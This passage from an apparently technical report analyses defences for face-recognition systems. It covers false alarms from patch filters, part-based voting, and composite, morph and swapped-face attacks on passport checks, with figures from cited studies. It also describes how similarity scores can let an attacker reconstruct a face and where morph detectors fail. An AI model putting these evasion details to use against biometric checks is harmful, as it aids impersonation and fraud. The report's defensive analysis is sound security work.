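Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is an attack and the filter's false alarm rate is 1%. If the filter detects every attack, it stops about 1,000 honest people for each attacker it catches. If it detects only half, it stops about 2,000. A filter that detects every attack would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 to stop only one honest person for each attacker.

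The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. At a site where one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, the same perfect detector would stop only about ten honest people for each attacker.

Under the first set of figures, an airport with 50,000 passengers a day would have 500 false alarms daily and one attack every two days. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them. The best algorithm in the 2023 results rejected only 0.13% of unmasked travellers, so stopping another 1% would delay almost nine times as many honest people.

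False alarms may also keep affecting the same people. If alarms occur at random in 1% of attempts, a worker who enters an office 500 times a year is stopped about five times. But if the filter reacts to permanent scars, the same 1% rate could mean that one worker in 100 is stopped every time. Ngan and colleagues similarly note that trying again may not help if the algorithm consistently fails on masks.

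### How to respond to a flagged face

The least disruptive response is to cover the suspected patch and continue. Suppose ordinary glasses cause all 1,000 false alarms and the results of the 100-person test apply. The ordinary recogniser would fail to identify about 358 of the 1,000 people after the filter covered their glasses, including about 106 whom it would have missed anyway. The recogniser trained on irregular blobs would fail to identify 86, including 59 whom it would have missed anyway. Most of the others would not notice the covering.

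Covering the same region in the photograph on file as well is risky, because it might make the system match strangers more often. Ngan and colleagues found that when both photographs contained masks, most algorithms matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often as they did without masks at the same threshold. When only the new photograph contained a mask, false matches usually became slightly less common. Raising the threshold to prevent the extra false matches would reject more honest users.

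Ngan and colleagues suggest making one embedding from the whole face and another from the area around the eyes, then using the eye-area embedding when either photograph shows a mask. A system could similarly use an embedding of the lower face when someone wears glasses. Two of the algorithms they tested already kept their false match rates roughly constant with any combination of masked and unmasked photographs.

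Covering a patch protects less against evasion than against impersonation, because someone on a police watch list also escapes if the cover itself prevents recognition. When the filter covered face-mask patches perfectly, the ordinary recogniser still failed to identify 38% of faces.

An operator can ask the person to remove the object, which uncovers the hidden part of the face and removes any patch. This works for most glasses, hats and masks, but not for beards, scars or many bandages, and some people wear face coverings for religious or medical reasons. Pulling a mask below the nose may be enough, because rejection rates were much lower in that position. An operator could also ask everyone to remove glasses before the first photograph, which would take everyone a little longer but avoid singling people out.

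A guard can judge cases that the software can't, and may easily recognise an honest user with a bandage. But if only one alarm in 1,000 is real, guards may stop taking alarms seriously. Ngan and colleagues did not test how well people resolve such cases.

At a staffed gate, an operator can combine all three responses. The system first covers the suspected patch and lets the person through if the rest of the face matches. If it doesn't match, the system asks the person to remove the object, and sends them to a guard only if they can't or still don't match. With the retrained recogniser, about 86 of the 1,000 honest people flagged would be asked to remove the object. The full sequence isn't possible at an unattended door, which has no guard, or with a camera filming a crowd, where nobody can ask people to take off their glasses.

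## Whether separate parts help or hinder the detection of composite faces

Voting among facial parts defends against a patch by discounting a part whose result differs from the others. If that part comes from someone else's face, the system may accept an altered photograph as genuine. The risk is greatest where people submit their own photographs, as in passport applications and online account opening, because they can edit them first.

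Suppose someone alters a photograph of a woman, Anna. A composite face might combine her eyes and nose with the mouth of a man, Ben. A morph blends the two faces throughout, so even the mouth is a mix of both. A rearranged face has only Anna's features, but some are in the wrong places. Researchers don't always distinguish these cases. For example, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) defines a morph as a composite image that matches other photographs of both people.

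### The cost of tolerating one bad part

In this example, a system compares the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth in a picture with those in Anna's photograph on file. It finds each part wherever it appears in the picture and counts it as a match if its similarity is at least 0.4. The scores below are invented and given in the order left eye, right eye, nose, mouth.

| Photograph | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Accepted as Anna if three parts must match | Accepted if all four must match |
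|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, unaltered | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anna with a patch over her mouth | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Anna with a scarf over her mouth | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | Yes | No |
| Composite with Ben's mouth | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Morph of Anna and Ben | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
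| Anna's features rearranged | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

If three matching parts out of four are enough, the system accepts the composite as well as Anna with a patch. Requiring all four rejects the composite but also rejects Anna in her scarf. Each of these photographs has three matching parts and one that fails, so no rule that only counts matches can distinguish them.

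Requiring all four parts to match would also reject more honest users who aren't wearing scarves. If each part of an honest user's face fails to match 2% of the time, independently of the others, requiring all four matches rejects 7.8% of honest users, while requiring three rejects only 0.2%.

### Reporting a disagreement instead of outvoting it

A better rule would depend on why the fourth part failed to match. A scarf hides the mouth, whereas the composite shows a clear mouth that isn't Anna's. The system could accept three matches when the fourth part is hidden, but call a guard when the fourth part is visible and doesn't match. If Ben's photograph is also on file, the system can report to the guard that the mouth matches his. An impersonation patch that imitates Ben's mouth could produce the same report, but the guard would want to know about a patch too.

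This rule could still stop nearly 8% of honest people under the assumptions above, because one of their visible parts fails to match. An operator could report only parts that score far below the others, but would then miss more composites of people who look alike.

Someone applying for a first passport may have no earlier photograph, but a system can still compare parts of the new photograph with each other. Nirkin, Wolf and colleagues (2020) did this in *DeepFake Detection Based on Discrepancies Between Faces and their Context* to detect face swaps, in which software replaces the inner face but leaves the hair, ears and neck. They trained one network to identify people from the inner face and another to identify them from its surroundings.

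Each network classifies a face as one of the same 8,631 people. For a stranger, its probabilities show which of those people the stranger resembles. The system subtracts one network's list of probabilities from the other's. With only three known people, the inner face might give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the surroundings (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which differ little. If the surroundings gave (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead, the large differences would suggest a swap.

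Nirkin and colleagues used these probabilities because the two networks' embeddings did not match well even for the same person. A system with separately trained eye and mouth networks would probably have the same problem. On images not used in training, the inner-face network identified 95.10% of people correctly, and the network for the surroundings identified 87.06%.

They combined this comparison with networks that detect traces of editing, and reported better results than earlier methods on three collections of manipulated faces. Comparing identities can reveal a mismatch even when the editing leaves no visible flaw. However, their system treats the inner face as one part, so replacing only the mouth with another person's might not change its result. Comparing the mouth with the eyes would be more direct, but a mouth identifies people less reliably than a whole inner face.

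Editing software can also reduce the mismatch. *Watch Out for the Confusing Faces* (2023) reports that the identity of a swapped face tends to lie between those of the two people. A composite made with similar software may therefore be partly a morph, in which the mouth taken from Ben has traces of Anna's.

### How whole-face recognisers respond to a swapped part

Systems that are not part-based can also tolerate a foreign part. Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022), in *What makes you, you?*, swapped facial parts between photographs of 50 people. Their software fitted a three-dimensional model to each face to line up the parts, then blended the edges and colours. They then tested VGG-Face on identifying the composite faces.

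| Part replaced | Identified as the original person | Identified as the donor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.15% | – |
| Mouth | 92.45% | 0% |
| Nose | 91.64% | 0% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 32.92% | 1.12% |
| Whole face | 3.65% | 37.80% |

VGG-Face usually identified the original person despite a foreign nose or mouth, so it was about as tolerant of these changes as a three-match vote. Replacing the eyes usually made it identify the face as a third person, which would help someone evade recognition but would seldom let them impersonate the donor. Three other recognisers were less affected by replaced eyes, ranking the original person first in 61% to 63% of cases and the donor first in 12% to 27%.

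Ferrari and colleagues also swapped parts between photographs of the same person. This lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the editing itself explains little of the effect of replacing the eyes. But it may explain most of the effect of replacing the nose, because another person's nose lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and the person's own nose from another photograph lowered it by 3.7.

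Other tests found recognisers more sensitive to the nose and mouth. In *Evading Face Recognition via Partial Tampering of Faces*, Majumdar, Agarwal and colleagues altered photographs of 226 people and compared them with unaltered ones, at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Replacing the mouth with another person's lowered the share of genuine pairs that OpenFace accepted from 85.91% to 17.05%. VGG-Face still accepted 94.97% with the mouth replaced, but only 66.90% with the nose replaced and 53.59% with the eyes replaced.

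These figures may exaggerate the effect of changing identity, because Majumdar and colleagues pasted in rectangles and blurred their edges without testing the same edits between photographs of one person. Their editing was cruder than in Ferrari and colleagues' test, which might explain why another person's nose affected VGG-Face more, although the two studies also measured recognition differently.

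Majumdar and colleagues also blended parts half-and-half instead of replacing them. VGG-Face then accepted 99.60% of genuine pairs with an altered mouth, 90.98% with an altered nose and 70.91% with altered eyes. Blending was therefore harder for VGG-Face to detect than replacement, as one would expect from the morph in the worked example.

### Why a vote can stop two people sharing a passport

Border authorities worry about morphs, or blended photographs, because one person can apply for a passport with a morph and let another use it. A vote among parts of the face offers some protection if the photograph is a composite rather than a blend.

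Suppose the passport photograph has Anna's eyes and Ben's nose and mouth. At the gate, Anna matches two of the four parts and Ben matches the other two, so neither has the three needed for a majority. More generally, if each of the $n$ parts matches only one of the two people, their matches add up to at most $n$. Two majorities would require more than $n$, so the composite can pass for at most one of them. This limit does not apply to a morph, because each of its parts can match both people.

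A whole-face recogniser has no such limit. In *Deep Composite Face Image Attacks*, Singh and Ramachandra (2022) tested whether composites would match both contributors. They paired lookalikes from a set of 1,000 computer-generated people. Software divided each face image into skin, eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background, then combined selected regions from each pair. An image generator filled in any gaps and redrew the result as a complete face.

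They made 526 combinations for each pair and reported 14 in detail, with the false acceptance rate set at 0.1%. Six of the 14 took each selected region from only one person, as a true composite does, and ArcFace matched both contributors in 58.1% to 72.5% of cases. The other eight took at least one region from both people, so they were partly morphs, and ArcFace's rate rose to between 71.4% and 89.9%. FaceNet was the most vulnerable of the four recognisers, matching both contributors in 95.4% to 97.7% of cases across all 14 combinations.

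Real composites would probably succeed less often. The second image of each computer-generated person came from a tiny change to the generator's input, so it was probably much closer to the first than two real photographs of one person would be. The faces in each pair also looked alike before they were combined.

Similar faces could also weaken the vote, because Anna's nose might match Ben's well enough to count for both. Redrawing the whole face could mix their identities further. Singh and Ramachandra did not test a part-based recogniser, so it is unclear how much protection would remain against their images.

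### How well detectors find composites and morphs

Singh and Ramachandra ran three existing morph detectors on the same 14 combinations. The best had an equal error rate of 28.4% to 34.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither of the others got below 37.3%. When the best detector was set to miss 10% of the composites, it wrongly flagged 57.2% to 72.1% of unaltered faces.

These detectors were trained on morphs of real photographs. In this test, even the unaltered faces came from an image generator, so the detectors could not use traces of artificial images to tell them from the composites. The results show that existing morph detectors can fail on composites, but a detector trained on composites of real people might do much better.

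Human observers also struggled to tell whether faces were composites. Of the 51 who took part, 40 had no previous knowledge of the problem. Observers did best on some of the combinations that mixed several regions, and Singh and Ramachandra suggest that mismatched features helped. But they judged only 46% of unaltered faces correctly, calling the rest composites, so their better results on composites may partly reflect a tendency to suspect every face. The five observers with advanced knowledge were better at spotting composites but worse at recognising unaltered faces.

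Majumdar and colleagues trained a detector on the same kinds of edit used to test it. The detector used each photograph and a version that kept only fine detail, and it classified 91.44% of photographs correctly. It detected 89.67% of altered faces and wrongly flagged 6.78% of originals. On face swaps made with software not used in its training data, its accuracy was 93.69% for low-quality videos but 71.17% for high-quality ones, so careful editing can hide much of what it detects.

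The most recent test of separate parts, *FD-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026), describes a morph detector that examines both the whole picture and four parts (each eye, the nose and the mouth). In natural photographs, patterns weaken in a fairly regular way as they get finer. The detector fits a line to this decline and looks for departures from it, since morphing tends to disturb medium and fine detail.

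They trained it on artificial faces and tested it on two collections made with other software. The average equal error rate was 1.85% on one and 6.12% on the other. Combining parts with the whole face helped considerably on the harder collection. With an extra set of morphs included, the average was 16.62% for the whole face alone, 16.65% for the parts alone and 5.10% for both together. On one type of morph, the parts alone had an equal error rate of 58.70%, worse than guessing, compared with 1.30% for the whole face.

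The averages make the detector seem closer to practical use than it is. On the harder collection, when the detector was limited to missing 1% of morphs, it wrongly flagged an average of 40.10% of genuine photographs. The first collection also includes only 204 genuine photographs, according to *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*. Even if a test on 204 photographs produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would be high for a busy border.

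FD-MAD might do worse on composites because of how it combines the parts. Each part receives a probability $p_r$ of being genuine or morphed. The system considers every way of labelling the four parts and gives each labelling a penalty of

$$E(z)=-\sum_r\log p_r(z_r)+0.9\sum_{i<j}|z_i-z_j|$$

where $z_r$ is 1 if the part is labelled genuine and 0 if it is labelled morphed. The second sum adds 0.9 for every pair of parts with different labels. Labellings with lower penalties count more, in proportion to $e^{-E}$, and the final score for the parts is the expected share that are genuine.

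Suppose both eyes and the nose each have a 0.9 probability of being genuine, but the mouth has only 0.1. A simple average gives 0.70. The formula gives about 0.87 because it discounts the mouth's score for differing from the others, so the face looks more genuine. Discounting an isolated low score makes sense for a morph, which affects the whole face, because that score may be a mistake. In a composite, the suspicious part may be the only evidence, so a composite detector should keep the lowest score or report the difference between parts.

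### What separate scores could reveal to an attacker

Reports of disagreement should go to the operator, not to the person submitting the photograph. Mansourifar and Shi (2020), in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack*, studied an attacker who wanted to learn what someone in a recogniser's database looked like. The attacker knew nothing about the recogniser's design and saw only a similarity score for each submitted face. The attacker tried different combinations of drawn features and kept those that scored higher, gradually producing a face that resembled the target.

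Mansourifar and Shi report that all three reconstructions they tested matched their targets on at least 9 of 17 traits, such as baldness and a big nose. This is weak evidence of a likeness, because many of the matches were for traits that both faces lacked, such as a double chin, and two unrelated men would also both lack many of these.

Separate scores would make such a search much easier. The collection's 302 interchangeable features, including 100 pairs of eyes and 73 mouths, could form about 31 billion faces. If the recogniser returned an independent score for every feature, an attacker could find the best of each kind with at most 302 submissions. A single accept-or-reject answer would give the attacker much less information.

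The proposed defence uses a face detector's score for how face-like a picture is. The drawn composites usually scored below nearly all of the six real faces in each comparison. When the system flags a picture as a possible composite, it returns a false similarity of 100% to mislead the search. This may work against crude drawings, but the smoother faces that Singh and Ramachandra generated would probably score highly.

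### Right parts in the wrong places

A system that scores parts without checking their positions can accept a rearranged face. If it averages four similarities of 0.7, the result is 0.7 however the parts are arranged.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network that recognises objects without using the positions of their parts. BagNet, which also underlies one of the provable patch defences, scores small squares of an image and averages the results. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, its five best guesses included the right category for 87.6% of photographs of objects. Because averaging ignores where the squares are, five loose wheels give BagNet stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary picture of a bicycle does.

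Networks that see the whole image can also rely little on layout. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images scrambled to keep local patterns but not the overall arrangement. Its accuracy, again counting the five best guesses, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also found that more accurate networks relied more on relationships between distant parts, so modern face recognisers may be less easily misled. The test used objects, and this report has no comparable result for faces.

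Whether a part-based recogniser detects a misplaced part also depends on how it finds the parts. If it always takes the mouth from the same place in an aligned picture, a nose in that place should fail to match, but if it searches the whole picture for the best mouth, a misplaced one can pass. The distance formula in DeepFace-EMD has a similar weakness because it lets any region in one face match any region in the other. However, the network's description of each region may also reflect its surroundings, which would make some rearrangements detectable.

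A geometric check could first confirm that the eyes are above the nose and the nose above the mouth. Connection rules like ROCK's could help here. The check could then compare distances. Suppose the eyes are 35 pixels apart and the mouth is 40 pixels below them, a ratio of 1.14. If the person turns their head 30 degrees, the eyes appear about 30 pixels apart and the ratio rises to 1.32. The check has to allow for such changes, so it will catch a mouth on the forehead more reliably than one moved a few pixels.

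Checking symmetry is not enough to detect composite faces. Singh and Ramachandra selected frontal faces by comparing the angle between the eye, nose and corner of the mouth on the left with the same angle on the right. Swapping the nose and mouth along the middle of the face would change both angles equally, so the face would still pass. A geometric check would also miss a well-made composite or morph, because its features are all in the right places.

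When the top half of one face is aligned with the bottom half of another, the result looks like a new person, and observers find it hard to recognise either half. Psychologists call this the composite face effect. Recognition is easier when the halves are misaligned. A guard may therefore notice a rearranged face immediately but accept a composite as an unfamiliar person. A part-based system could help by showing the guard which features do not match.

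### Whether to look for composites before or after filtering

A filter meant to remove patches may also remove evidence that a face is a composite. This is a reason to check the original photograph before filtering it, but it is inferred from how filters and detectors work, and researchers do not seem to have tested it directly.

A row of pixels crossing the edge of a pasted mouth might have brightness values of 100, 100, 100, 120, 120 and 120, with a step of 20 at the edge. If a filter replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the largest step falls to about 7, which gives a detector that looks for abrupt edges a much weaker signal. The damage depends on the filter, since a median filter would leave this edge unchanged.

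Compression could be especially unhelpful because, as in the earlier JPEG example, it might erase the faint traces at the edges of a carefully made composite but leave a bold patch almost intact.

Two of the detectors described above rely partly on such detail. Adding the fine-detail version of the picture raised the accuracy of Majumdar and colleagues' detector from 87.61% to 91.44%, and FD-MAD looks for changes in medium and fine detail. Paulo and colleagues used pictures of 500 by 500 pixels because earlier work suggested that higher resolution preserves more traces of morphing.

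Repainting a foreign mouth to suit the rest of the face also removes the evidence that the mouth was foreign. It could also make a genuine photograph look altered. FD-MAD detected every morph in a collection made with a diffusion model and flagged no genuine photographs. A detector that sensitive might flag an honest user's picture after a diffusion-based filter has repainted part of it. Covering a suspected patch with a plain block would also create new edges.

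The system should therefore keep the original photograph and search it for traces of editing. For recognition, it can make a filtered copy so that a patch has less influence on whom it identifies. To compare parts, it could use a copy with the suspected patch covered and treat any covered part as hidden rather than as a mismatch. It should not use a repainted copy for this, because the new mouth would belong to neither Anna nor Ben.

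Checking the original exposes the forensic detector to the patch, and an attacker who knows about the detector may design the patch to fool it too. The system could run the detector again on a copy with the suspected patch covered, ignoring the edges of the cover. If the detector flags only one version, a person should examine the original. This would take more computing time and could cause more false alarms. To test whether this is worthwhile, researchers could apply each filter to the same composites and genuine photographs, then compare how many composites the detector finds at the same false alarm rate.
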